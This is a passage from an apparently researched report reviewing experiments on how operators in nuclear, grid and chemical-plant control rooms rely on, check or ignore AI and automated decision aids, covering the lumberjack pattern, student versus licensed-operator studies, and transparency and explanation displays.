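| 3 | Time before reactor temperature rose sharply | 788 | 680 | No |

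Amazu and colleagues, who reanalysed the data in 2025, define the measure in the last row as survival time for this scenario, or how long the participant kept the reactor under control. Mietkiewicz and colleagues list it as a response time, which suggests that lower is better. If it is survival time, the group with the tool did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance.

Some of the speed in the first two scenarios probably came from early warning. The tool reported a fault before the plant's own alarm sounded, while the other group had no prompt until then. A third group with an equally early alarm but no advice would have shown how much the recommendation contributed. Without one, the saving of nearly three minutes in the first scenario can only be attributed to the alert and the advice together.

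Acting sooner did not clearly prevent failures. In the tank scenarios, Amazu and colleagues counted an error if the plant shut down or the pressure failed to recover. In the reactor scenario, they counted one if the temperature reached its highest alarm. The error rate did not differ significantly between the two groups in any scenario. In the second scenario, people with the tool set the pump more accurately and the consequences were less serious. But Abbas and colleagues found that consequences and recovery were nearly the same in both groups when averaged over all three scenarios.

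Colouring alarms by priority, a much simpler aid, did better than the AI tool in the reactor scenario, which was the hardest. Two other groups in the campaign used paper procedures, one with alarms coloured red, orange or yellow by priority and the other with all alarms in white. The group with coloured alarms made significantly fewer errors in this scenario. This may be due to chance, since Amazu and colleagues ran about thirty tests for that comparison and would expect one or two false positives. Still, the AI tool produced no such improvement, even though people most need help during an alarm flood.

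The gain in speed is consistent with older work. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students used a tool to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. With the tool, they took 25 percent less time to decide and made 25 percent fewer errors.

### Did they understand the plant less well?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues report lower situation awareness among participants with the tool, and suggest that these participants relied on it too heavily. On SPAM, in which a researcher asks questions during the task, the group with the tool scored lower overall and on two of the three parts, monitoring and intervention. But none of the ten ratings on SART, which participants fill in afterwards, differed significantly between the groups.

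The SPAM result is weaker than it looks because some questions differed between the two groups. According to the list of questions that Amazu and colleagues published, participants without the tool had to say which of two alarms they should check first, and why, while those with the tool were asked "What is the AI decision support system about?" Next, the first group was asked why an alarm had come on, and the second was asked what the tool's suggestion was and whether it was clear. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5 and almost certainly knew who had the tool.

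The timing of the questions also differed. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, write that most participants heard their first question around the sixth minute, while those with the tool could hear it as early as the second. Participants questioned four minutes earlier may well have known less about the plant because they had less time to look at it.

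Over-reliance also does not fit the results within the group that had the tool. Abbas and colleagues found that people who followed its control values more closely had higher SPAM scores. If dependence on the advice had reduced their awareness, their scores should have been lower. But this correlation is hard to interpret too, since participants who paid attention to the suggestions would naturally do better on questions about them. Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract that the tool increased situation awareness, but in their own comparison the group with the tool scored lower on both SPAM and SART.

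Mietkiewicz and colleagues' claim that the tool noticeably reduced workload is also doubtful. Of the six NASA-TLX ratings, only frustration was significantly lower with the tool, and the overall score did not differ significantly. Testing six ratings and an overall score gives about a 30 percent chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Heart rate was lower with the tool, but the difference was significant in some statistical tests and not in others. The researchers had usable heart rate data from only 31 people and did not adjust for individual differences in heart rate. Less frustration is a real benefit if the finding holds up, but it does not mean that the work took less thought.

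### Good advice that people ignored

Researchers observing the sessions saw a good deal of under-reliance on the tool. Many participants chose the on-screen procedures over its advice. Some turned to the tool only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure, and several did not notice its suggestion at first. Others followed the advice but skipped a crucial step.

Participants also had trouble when they tried to use the tool and the procedure together. The tool's instructions were shorter than the procedure and changed with the state of the plant, so the two could appear to conflict even when both were sound. Amazu and colleagues saw participants become confused, perform worse and then stop using the tool. Eye-tracking supports the impression that participants had very different habits. One looked almost only at the AI's advice, another only at the procedures, and another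 checked the advice against the procedures.

The reaction times also support this. With the tool, they averaged 107 seconds in the first scenario, with a standard deviation of 131. Because reaction times can't be negative, a spread that wide suggests that many people acted almost at once and a few took several minutes. The average alone therefore doesn't show that some participants got nothing from the advice.

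The observers recorded these behaviours without counting them, so the share of good advice that people rejected is unknown. Rejection is also hard to define here, because a participant who ignored the suggestion box and carried out the same steps from the procedure lost some time but did nothing wrong.

Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the tool's suggestions until the operator asks for them, and encouraging operators to rely on their own judgement first. This could preserve independent thinking, but operators would lose the early warning, which may have been the tool's most useful feature.

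### AutoCAMS and advice that stays wrong

A series of experiments in Germany used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft cabin's life-support system. Participants keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits and deal with faults such as leaks and stuck valves, while also doing small side tasks. An automated aid diagnoses each fault, and in some trials its diagnosis is wrong. Participants can check the diagnosis against raw data such as tank levels and flows, but they have to open those displays, and the software logs each display they open. Because the researchers know which readings would confirm or refute a diagnosis, they can measure how much of the necessary checking each person did.

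Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, used this method with 24 participants. Participants generally checked less than they needed to before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid then gave a false diagnosis, those who made a commission error by following it tended to have checked least, though some who had checked too little avoided the error.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared manual work with three versions of an automated aid. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also recommended steps to fix it, and the third carried out those steps once the participant agreed. Participants dealt with faults better and reported less workload with an aid, and the size of the benefit depended on how much the aid did.

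Participants checked too little and followed wrong diagnoses with all three versions of the aid, including when the repair was left to them. When the researchers took the aid away and participants had to manage faults alone, only those who had used the most automated version had problems. This gives some support to Choi and Kim's view that the most important change in a nuclear procedure system comes when the software starts to carry out the steps. Carrying out the steps by hand seems to preserve the ability to do so later, but it apparently does little to make people question the diagnosis.

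In a second experiment, the same researchers studied how checking changes with experience. Seeing the aid fail affected participants' behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. Of the participants who followed wrong diagnoses, some had skipped relevant data, some had opened it without taking it in, and others had looked at it but discounted what contradicted the aid.

### The lumberjack pattern

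Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine work, and their workload tended to fall, though less consistently. When the automation failed, however, people with more of it performed worse and had lower situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack pattern, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

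The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In a control room, a contingency analysis that lists future overloads only analyses information, but an advisory tool that recommends a switching plan chooses an action. If the finding applies to control rooms, a grid company could get much of the benefit of AI at less risk by having it diagnose problems and leaving operators to find the remedies. Operators would then lose AI's help in finding remedies, where it has the most to add.

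There is reason for caution in applying this pattern, because it may depend on the kind of failure and on who takes part. A tool may stop working, in which case the operator knows it has gone and has to do the job by hand, or it may keep giving wrong advice. In the first AutoCAMS experiment of Manzey and colleagues, more automation worsened performance when the tool stopped working but not when it gave wrong advice. An experiment with licensed nuclear crews contradicts the pattern.

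Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the tool fails, which this pattern does not show. Suppose a more automated tool saves 2 minutes on each ordinary fault but adds 30 minutes whenever it fails. It saves time overall if it fails less than about once in 16 faults. A control room might still reject the tool, because losing 30 minutes in an emergency can do far more damage than many small delays on ordinary days.

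### People and AI in other fields

The largest collection of evidence on joint decisions by people and AI comes from outside the control room. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone mentioned earlier, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, turned out better.

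A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose a person alone is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the AI in 90. The person reviews the AI's answers, corrects 5 of its 10 mistakes and wrongly changes 9 of its 90 correct answers. Together they are right in 86 cases, six more than the person alone and four fewer than the AI alone.

Those experiments tested systems from 2023 or earlier, so they are now a poor guide to what AI can do. But the losses arose when the AI was better at the task than the human, and this will be true of more tasks as AI improves.

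In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) of Ohio State University studied what happens when AI predictions are misleading. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge which patients in ten historical cases were heading for an emergency. Participants saw the patient data alone or with an AI prediction, an AI explanation or both. The researchers deliberately included cases on which the algorithm had done well and others on which it had done badly.

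Participants did roughly 50 to 60 percent better with the AI than without it when it was most accurate. Their performance fell by around 100 percent when it was most misleading, even though they had the evidence against the prediction in front of them. Explanations did not remove the problem, since every version of the AI helped performance when it was right and harmed it when it was wrong.

On those figures, if every case mattered equally, strongly accurate predictions would have to be nearly twice as common as strongly misleading ones for the tool to help on balance. The study's design also shows why reporting only an average can mislead. A tool that is usually right can improve average performance while making its users much worse at the few cases where it is wrong, and in a hospital or a control room those cases may matter most.

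### How far students can stand in for operators

Students are reasonable substitutes for operators in studies of attention or screen layout. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices are prone to complacency, so if students fail to check a diagnosis, operators may too. Experiments with students are also an inexpensive way to find design faults. In the formaldehyde simulator, one participant hit the emergency shutdown when trying to close a window because both buttons were blue, a mistake that an experienced operator in a hurry could also make.

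Students are poor substitutes for operators where the result depends on knowing the plant. After less than an hour of instruction, a participant has little knowledge with which to judge a plausible recommendation. Students may therefore accept more advice than operators would, both good and bad, as the less experienced pathologists mentioned earlier did. The rates at which students catch errors and override correct advice could both differ from those of operators.

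The loss of skill that worried Bainbridge is even harder to study this way. The AutoCAMS participants learned a new task and soon afterwards had to do it unaided. Their difficulties show that an aid can interfere with practice over a few hours, which is different from an expert losing skill over a decade.

Laboratory sessions are also short, which affects how much participants trust an aid. A participant who sees an aid fail after a dozen correct diagnoses has had only one session to become complacent, and knows that the researchers are watching. An operator may see thousands of good recommendations before a bad one, which may come at the end of a night shift. The operator also has more to lose by being wrong, and usually has colleagues in the room who might object. Participants in the formaldehyde plant study worked alone and could turn only to a supervisor, whose part the researchers had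 scripted. When the supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, none of them managed to leave the other alarms alone.

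## Simulator experiments with professional operators

It is hard to guess how far the student results apply to licensed operators, who know the plant, work in crews with set roles, and have years of practice in following procedures and questioning one another's readings. A colleague might catch a mistake that a student working alone would miss, but a crew might also trust familiar equipment more than a newcomer would. Researchers can test professionals in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room driven by a model of the whole plant. Much of the argument about these experiments is over how much researchers can conclude from a handful of crews.

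### A relief valve that would not close

In the lumberjack pattern, more automation helps in routine work but makes failures harder to handle. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), which tested this pattern on licensed crews in a nuclear simulator in Norway, is the main challenge to it.

The automation was software that took crews through written procedures, with four settings ranging from manual work to a high degree of automation. It is similar to the on-screen procedure systems that Choi and Kim describe. It is quite different from a tool that devises its own remedies, because an operator can read the procedure and know what the software should do next.

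Each scenario began with a routine test of the system that relieves excess pressure. For about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves they control had closed again. One relief valve stayed open, and the software could not continue because the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step. The crew was then supposed to shut a separate block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then set off the relief system again, as did a later automatic reactor shutdown. Both times, the stuck valve let coolant escape until somebody closed the block valve. Each crew went through four versions of the scenario, each with a different faulty valve and degree of automation.

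Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack pattern. Neither workload nor the crews' handling of the stuck valve changed significantly. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 lecture slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give the statistics and date the sessions to 2002.

| Measure | Change as automation increased | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
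| Response time | Not significant | – |
| Task performance score | Not significant | – |
| Workload | Not significant | – |
| Situation awareness | Rose | 30% (test for a steady trend) |
| Operators' rating of their cooperation with the automation | Worsened | 41% |
| Operators' rating of how well they stayed in the loop | Worsened | 20% |

The last two rows cast doubt on the claim that automation did no harm. The operators found the more automated versions harder to work with and felt more cut off from the process, and these effects were statistically stronger than the gain in situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning give the ratings little weight because performance did not suffer. The operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar software. They may also have sensed that they would struggle in a worse event than the four they faced, which only an experienced person could judge and the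 performance scores could not show.

### Did situation awareness really improve?

The evidence for the improvement is moderate. A general test for any difference among the four settings gave a p-value of 0.05, at the usual significance threshold, while a test for a steady upward trend gave 0.01. Both tests used ratings from 22 individual operators. Members of the same crew watch the same events and talk to each other, so their ratings provide less independent evidence than ratings from 22 operators working separately would.

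The researchers used an unusual measure. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process parameters had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings agreed with those of plant experts. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, object that this partly tests general knowledge of the system. (DOA stands for degree of automation.) An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A good score also does not show how early a crew understood what was happening, because they gave their ratings after they had had the whole scenario to work it out.

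The crews were questioned afterwards because questions during an emergency interrupt them. Still, the result supports a more modest claim than the headline, namely that crews with more automation came away with at least as good an idea of what had mattered.

Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for nuclear emergencies and reached a different result. The most automated form improved performance and lowered mental workload, but it also reduced situation awareness. Whether automation raises or lowers awareness may therefore depend on how the software divides the work, or on how researchers measure awareness.

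### Whether the tool failed at all

Three of the four people who wrote the critique had also worked on the meta-analysis behind the lumberjack pattern, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their central objection is a good one. In the Norwegian experiment, a valve failed while the procedure software worked as designed. Wickens and colleagues wanted a scenario in which the software itself became unavailable, suggested a wrong step or left out something critical. They point out that software that keeps working could well help a crew manage a plant fault, and that more such help might be better.

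This problem is common in real plants. The automation works as designed, but the plant is no longer in the state the designers assumed, and the crew has to take over whatever the cause. The experiment tests that handover realistically, but it had no wrong-advice trials because the software stopped instead of telling the crew to carry on with the relief valve open.

The two sides disagree about what the performance scores represent. Before the experiment appeared in print, Jamieson and Skraaning listed its result in a table under routine performance. The 2020 paper treats the scores as performance under failure and states that the study did not measure routine performance. The study therefore left half of the supposed trade-off untested, as Wickens and colleagues also complain.

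The study also used only eight crews. Suppose that more automation slows crews down by an amount that varies from crew to crew with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. In a simple comparison of two settings, eight crews would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect only if the average slowdown were about 70 seconds or more. They would probably miss an average delay of 40 seconds, which could matter a great deal in an emergency.

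In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which by their calculation raised the statistical power to 94 percent, and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. Power is calculated for an assumed effect size, so a small harm remains possible, but a large one now looks unlikely, at least for this kind of software and fault.

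Repetition may have hidden some of the harm. Surprise is a large part of what makes automation failures dangerous, and a crew that had already seen one stuck relief valve would hardly be surprised by the next. Even so, only some crews found the block valve quickly. Others tried less useful approaches, and some never solved the problem, although they were licensed operators who had already seen the fault during the routine test.

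### The dispute with Kaber

The dispute had started earlier, over whether designers should think in levels of automation at all. David Kaber, a human factors researcher, conceded in a position paper that experiments on these levels gave inconsistent results. Kaber still wanted to keep the levels, because designers find them useful and have no ready replacement, and proposed dividing them more finely to improve the predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the approach was by then 65 years old and had still not succeeded.

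Jamieson and Skraaning's best-known argument is that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise, and in another, participants did a futuristic task that only partly matched what they knew. The other two studied professionals doing something close to their own work, one with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots. Across the four experiments, they found little sign of the predicted effects.

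The count shows that the meta-analysis cannot support conclusions about professionals, but it does not show that they are immune to the lumberjack pattern. Only one of the four studies, the one with air traffic controllers, measured how well people did their main task after the automation had failed. It had 20 participants, and the difference was not significant but was in the direction the pattern predicts. Of the other three, one had six participants and another had three per condition, so they would usually find nothing significant even if the effect existed. Wickens and colleagues fairly complain that Jamieson and Skraaning attached warnings to the studies that supported the pattern and none to those that contradicted it.

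Some of their supporting evidence is just as weak. In a French simulator experiment, also in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. The test statistics correspond to six participants, who worked alone and could ignore the procedure software. Most were engineers, although a summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators.

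In a 2009 experiment, automation ran a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when a crew had lost track of what the process was doing. They identified 17 probable cases and examined them with plant experts. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the expected harm to performance did not occur. But the researchers had varied the staffing, displays and difficulty without varying the degree of automation, so they could not compare the results with those from a less automated plant.

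Jamieson and Skraaning are more convincing when they question whether anyone can measure the degree of automation in a real plant. In a 1998 experiment, plant experts had sorted six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce that sorting from simulator records of how many controllers, protections and automatic sequences had acted, for how long, and how often people had done the work by hand. Every sensible formula gave a different answer, and the two researchers found they could justify almost any classification.

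If 40 automatic devices each act for a few seconds in one scenario and 3 controllers run for an hour in another, the first is more automated by number of actions and the second by total running time. Kaber's finer levels would not help with this, since people would still have to agree on what to count.

Practitioners disagree about levels of automation too. Kaber could cite the car industry, where the standards body has adopted a scale of driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that several airlines wrote rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that no single scale describes. Nobody said yes when a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

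The levels also do not address some decisions that control room designers have to make. Designers must decide whether a crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all. They must also decide whether one operator should handle the exchange with the software or whether the whole crew should be able to see it. The second decision directly affects oversight, because colleagues cannot object to a recommendation that only one person has seen.

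### Can students stand in for licensed operators?

Much of this dispute over small samples would go away if grid or nuclear regulators could trust results from students. The NRC has worked on this problem with the University of Central Florida, using a method called "equal but different". Researchers simplify the plant displays and procedures until students find the task about as demanding as licensed operators find the real one.

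*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed three of the resulting studies. In two of them, 71 students and 18 expert operators did the same 12 steps on a touchscreen simulator. Each step involved checking an instrument once, watching a value for changes, or operating a control. Students and experts gave similar workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire and did not differ significantly in measured heart activity, brain activity or blood flow to the brain. On a second questionnaire, however, the experts reported less demand on three scales, including those for judging positions and quantities.

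In the third study, 30 experts worked through a 69-step emergency procedure on a conventional simulator with physical controls. Twelve of the 30 rated their overall workload as high, compared with 1 of the 18 experts who used the touchscreen. The two groups of experts differed more from each other than the touchscreen experts did from the students. Both the equipment and the procedure changed between the studies, so either could be the cause. Still, a change of scenario evidently can matter as much as a change of participant.

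This is reasonable evidence that students can help to find tasks that overload people, although the result is partly built into the method because the researchers had adjusted the task to make it equally demanding for both groups. *Novices as models of expert operators* suitably limits its claim to students standing in for experts to help identify safety concerns related to workload. A workload questionnaire cannot show whether students would accept the same bad advice as operators. A student and an operator may find a check equally tiring while only the operator realises that the reading makes no sense.

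The NRC has also tested formerly licensed operators, who are easier to recruit than working crews. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*, Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023) had them follow an emergency procedure on a full-scale conventional simulator and on a smaller digital one. The researchers concluded that results from digital simulators can be "conditionally generalized" to conventional control rooms.

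In that experiment, a member of the research team played the senior reactor operator, who directs the crew. Real crews can reach a good outcome in many ways, which makes their sessions hard to compare. A scripted leader keeps them all on the same path, but the crew loses a person who might have challenged a doubtful step. An experiment on advisory tools with the same setup could therefore underestimate how many errors a real crew would catch.

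*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports two later experiments on automation. Participants acted as reactor operators in a three-person crew and followed emergency procedures. The first experiment compared software that waits for the operator's approval with software that goes ahead unless the operator objects.

The second version, which gave operators a right of veto, increased time pressure and workload in some scenarios, especially in simpler tasks, though one would expect it to be less work. This is possibly because a veto has a deadline. The same software also produced faster responses in some tasks but not in others. Participants trusted the two versions about equally. Their general attitude to automation, which the researchers had measured beforehand, was a better predictor of how they would use it.

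These findings suggest that an operator on the loop does not necessarily have an easier job than one in the loop. They cover workload, speed and trust, but not the share of wrong advice that participants caught. The NRC's programme also uses participants ranging from students to former operators and plant designers, so its findings may not apply to working crews.

### Two crews in Idaho

*Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017) describes Idaho National Laboratory's evaluation of a prototype meant to assist nuclear operators. (HMI means human-machine interface.) Two licensed three-person crews from a US utility tried it in a full-scale simulator with glass panels. The prototype covered the chemical and volume control system, which regulates the amount and chemistry of the reactor's cooling water.

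Because the simulator's panels were touchscreens, the laboratory could display either the existing analogue control board or a hybrid board, with part of the original replaced by the new design. The hybrid had a large overview display and smaller touch displays beside the familiar safety indicators and controls, and the crews could compare it with the board they knew. The evaluation produced a list of problems with the display style, remarks on how operators would use the displays, and points for the designers to consider.

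Two crews are enough for that purpose but too few to show whether the system made crews faster or safer. The evaluation was also not designed to measure how often operators would make a mistake by following the system.

### One engineer and a neural network

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a prototype called ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool), which is much closer to the AI advice discussed in this report. When a contingency analysis finds a problem, ACAT uses a neural network and a second algorithm to recommend a sequence of control actions.

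*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested machine learning assistance with a single participant, partly because the pandemic and the demands of grid operation had made operators almost impossible to recruit. The participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience in real-time control room operation. In a simulated control room, the participant acted as the coordinator responsible for a region's reliability, the operator who balances supply and demand, and the operator of the transmission lines.

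After a training session, the engineer worked through each of six scenarios twice, once with ACAT and once without it, and never saw the same scenario twice in one day. Each trial took about ten minutes. The engineer had to find the problem, choose a remedy and carry it out on a live simulation of the grid.

ACAT did not help the engineer, who worked slightly faster and took slightly fewer actions without it, though neither difference was significant. Heart rate measurements suggested that mental load rose a little earlier with the tool. Average ratings for different aspects of trust in ACAT were between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, and in most scenarios the engineer trusted the operations manual more.

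These results are consistent because the engineer often disregarded the advice and relied on the manual and experience. Comparing performance with and without a tool is a poor way to judge its advice if the person hardly uses it.

The engineer explained the low trust. ACAT identified places on the grid by bus number, a label used in network models for the points where lines and equipment connect. Operators know substations by name, so they would have to translate each recommendation before judging it. ACAT also favoured actions that did not match normal operating procedures. Wenskovitch and colleagues acknowledge that it had serious limitations in weighing the other factors operators consider when choosing a remedy.

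This was under-reliance only if the advice was good, and operators may be right to ignore a recommendation that clears an overload by breaking with procedure. This kind of work seldom has a single correct answer to compare with. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, propose two scores that would help. One adds up how far every element of the grid is outside its limits, and the other adds up the changes the operator made to fix it.

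Suppose the engineer's remedy leaves one line 20 megavolt-amperes over its limit, and ACAT's rejected plan would have left two lines over by 30 and 40. The first score is then 20 for the engineer and 70 for ACAT, so the engineer was right to refuse. Running every rejected recommendation through the simulator would separate sound refusals from needless ones, if somebody also checked the plans against operating procedures, which neither score covers.

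Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that the extra mental load may have come from operators distrusting the recommendations and thinking about them too critically. They hope that operators who trust a future version enough to accept its advice quickly will have less to do. That would be a benefit if the advice were reliable. But the tool was at an early stage of development and operators were there to think critically about its advice, so a lower workload could just as well mean that they had stopped checking it. The researchers describe no planned trials with wrong advice, which could have shown whether operators were still checking.

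### What one participant can show

A single participant can expose a design fault. If a fault affects a share *p* of operators, the chance that at least one of *n* participants encounters it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Bus numbers would probably bother nearly everyone. If they bother 90 percent of operators, one participant has a 90 percent chance of revealing the problem and two have a 99 percent chance. For a fault that affects one operator in five, the chances are only 20 and 36 percent, and even eight participants would miss it about one time in six. Wenskovitch and colleagues, who describe their engineer as a pilot participant, wanted quick feedback for the developers and got it.

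One participant is not enough to estimate a rate across operators. Another operator might have trusted ACAT from the start, or have known the simulated grid well enough to see at once which recommendations were sound. Repeating the trials with the same engineer gives more information about that engineer but none about how operators differ. Repetition also allows learning to affect the results, and the engineer attributed the faster times in later trials to growing familiarity with the grid.

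A reasonably precise estimate of professional crews' catch rate requires about 92 wrong recommendations, as calculated earlier. A crew that met more than about four in a session would soon become suspicious, so the experiment would need at least 23 crews, nearly three times as many as in the Norwegian experiment. It would need even more if some crews were consistently better than others.

Regular training might be a cheaper source of such data. Licensed nuclear operators in the United States already have to requalify in simulators, and the NRC collects results from their training scenarios in a database called SACADA. If instructors gave each crew one piece of wrong advice during a normal session, researchers could build up data over a few years without taking anyone off shift for an experiment.

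## Experiments on ways to improve the operator's checking

Designers and trainers can change the information, practice and time that operators have for judging a tool's advice. In the earlier formula, a remedy should raise d, the share of wrong advice that operators catch, without raising f, the share of good advice that they needlessly override, and it has to fit into the time available. The best evidence from licensed control room crews is on displays that show what the automation is doing. Evidence for other remedies comes mostly from factory workers, radiologists, pilots and people recruited online, and two of the newest designs for nuclear control rooms have barely been tested on anyone.

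### Showing what the automation is doing

An operator who sees a valve close needs to know whether a colleague, a controller or a protection system closed it. Human factors researchers call automation transparent if the displays show what it is doing and why. Engineers in some other fields use "transparent" for automation that people do not notice, such as the electronic stability control that corrects a skidding car. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call the first kind "seeing-into" transparency and the second "seeing-through" transparency. Drivers can use stability control without understanding it, but an operator who must approve a recommendation needs to see something of how the tool arrived at it.

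*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on seeing-into transparency with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, the automation consisted of controllers, protections, interlocks (which block an action until certain conditions hold) and small programs, each acting on a single plant component. The transparent displays showed automatic activity beside the relevant component, and crews could open further displays for details of the controllers and programs.

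*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, reports that these displays helped crews respond faster to both minor and major upsets, notice more deviations in the process and achieve more of their goals. Crews also rated the work as less complex. Their self-rated situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when crews heard spoken messages about why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

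The third experiment appears to be the 2009 start-up discussed earlier, in which software carried out the procedures. In the less transparent condition, crews had to work out what the software was doing from the plant's readings. In the more transparent condition, they had two extra displays showing the current step, alerts, upcoming actions and a history of the software's actions. The displays made no difference to situation awareness, workload or how well crews met their goals, but crews who had them noticed fewer process deviations and did less to verify information about the plant's systems.

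Skraaning and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that showing operators more of what the automation is doing can overload them and distract them from their core tasks. Van de Merwe and colleagues similarly suggest that the crews had to monitor the plant and the software at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in the task and the kind of automation as well as in the displays. Crews in the component-level experiments also had some separate displays, so separate displays alone cannot explain the result. A good test would be to show the same information about the procedure software beside the affected pumps and valves.

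The drop in verification is worrying for advisory tools because a screen full of reasons for a switching plan could keep an operator from looking at the line flows. In one experiment in the review, airline pilots checked a planner's proposals less when they could see more of its reasoning. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that transparency reduced checking and saved time on high-risk decisions without making decisions more accurate. The researchers counted the reduced checking as a benefit. That is reasonable if people drop only needless checks, but over a longer period it could also turn into complacency.

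None of the nuclear experiments asked crews to accept or reject recommendations. Six of the 17 experiments in the review did something similar. Participants who saw more of the system's reasoning generally accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones, without a higher workload. Some responded more slowly and others faster. However, 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other people without expertise in the task. More recently, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, tested 34 ship navigators on a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload.

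Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could choose how much to see used automation no more accurately than those with a fixed setting. Designers might offer this choice in the hope of avoiding overload.

### Explanations of individual recommendations

A display can show that a controller is opening a valve because the pressure is low. A neural network's calculation is too complicated to show this way, so operators may have to settle for a simplified account of the reasons, such as a picture of which data most influenced its output.

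*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging test of such explanations, in which Siemens factory workers inspected images of electronic products for defects. All the workers saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100 and a picture of a faultless product. Some also saw an AI heatmap that marked possible defects. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays, again with or without a heatmap.

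| Participants | AI support | Wrong AI judgements overruled (d) | Correct AI judgements overruled (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Score only | 86.4% | 6.5% |
| Factory workers | Score and heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| Radiologists | Score only | 57.7% | 27.6% |
| Radiologists | Score and heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% |

The heatmap reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among the factory workers, who still took about five seconds per image. The radiologists took no longer with it either, but they followed more of the AI's judgements, both right and wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, the heatmap would prevent 92 needless overrides per 1,000 cases, but the radiologists would miss about 3.5 more of the AI's errors. The heatmap would then be worth using unless catching one AI error mattered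 more than avoiding about 27 needless overrides, which it might well if the error was a missed cancer.

The tasks probably account for some of the difference. A factory worker can compare a marked spot with the same spot on the faultless product, but a radiologist still has to decide whether a marked spot is a lesion, which is most of the original problem. This fits a series of five studies with 731 participants that *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises. In those studies, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

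A grid operator may therefore gain little from knowing which measurements carried most weight in a neural network. It is more useful to tell the operator which line a plan relieves and which outage would be most dangerous afterwards, because the operator can test both in an ordinary power-flow program. Similarly, an explanation of a plant diagnosis could include a reading that would be different if the diagnosis were wrong.

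*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), which examined 37 studies, suggests that experts rely less on case-by-case explanations because they can read the raw data themselves, and care more about how the model works in general. However, the studies' results were contradictory, even on whether experts show automation bias, and too few of the studies tested the people who would use the system.

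Some evidence supports explaining the tool in advance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave participants a simplified ship-collision task with an imperfect aid, and told them beforehand which features of the situation the aid took into account. Participants followed its advice more and performed better. The briefing took no time during the task, which would be a large advantage in a 5-minute emergency.

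### Confidence scores

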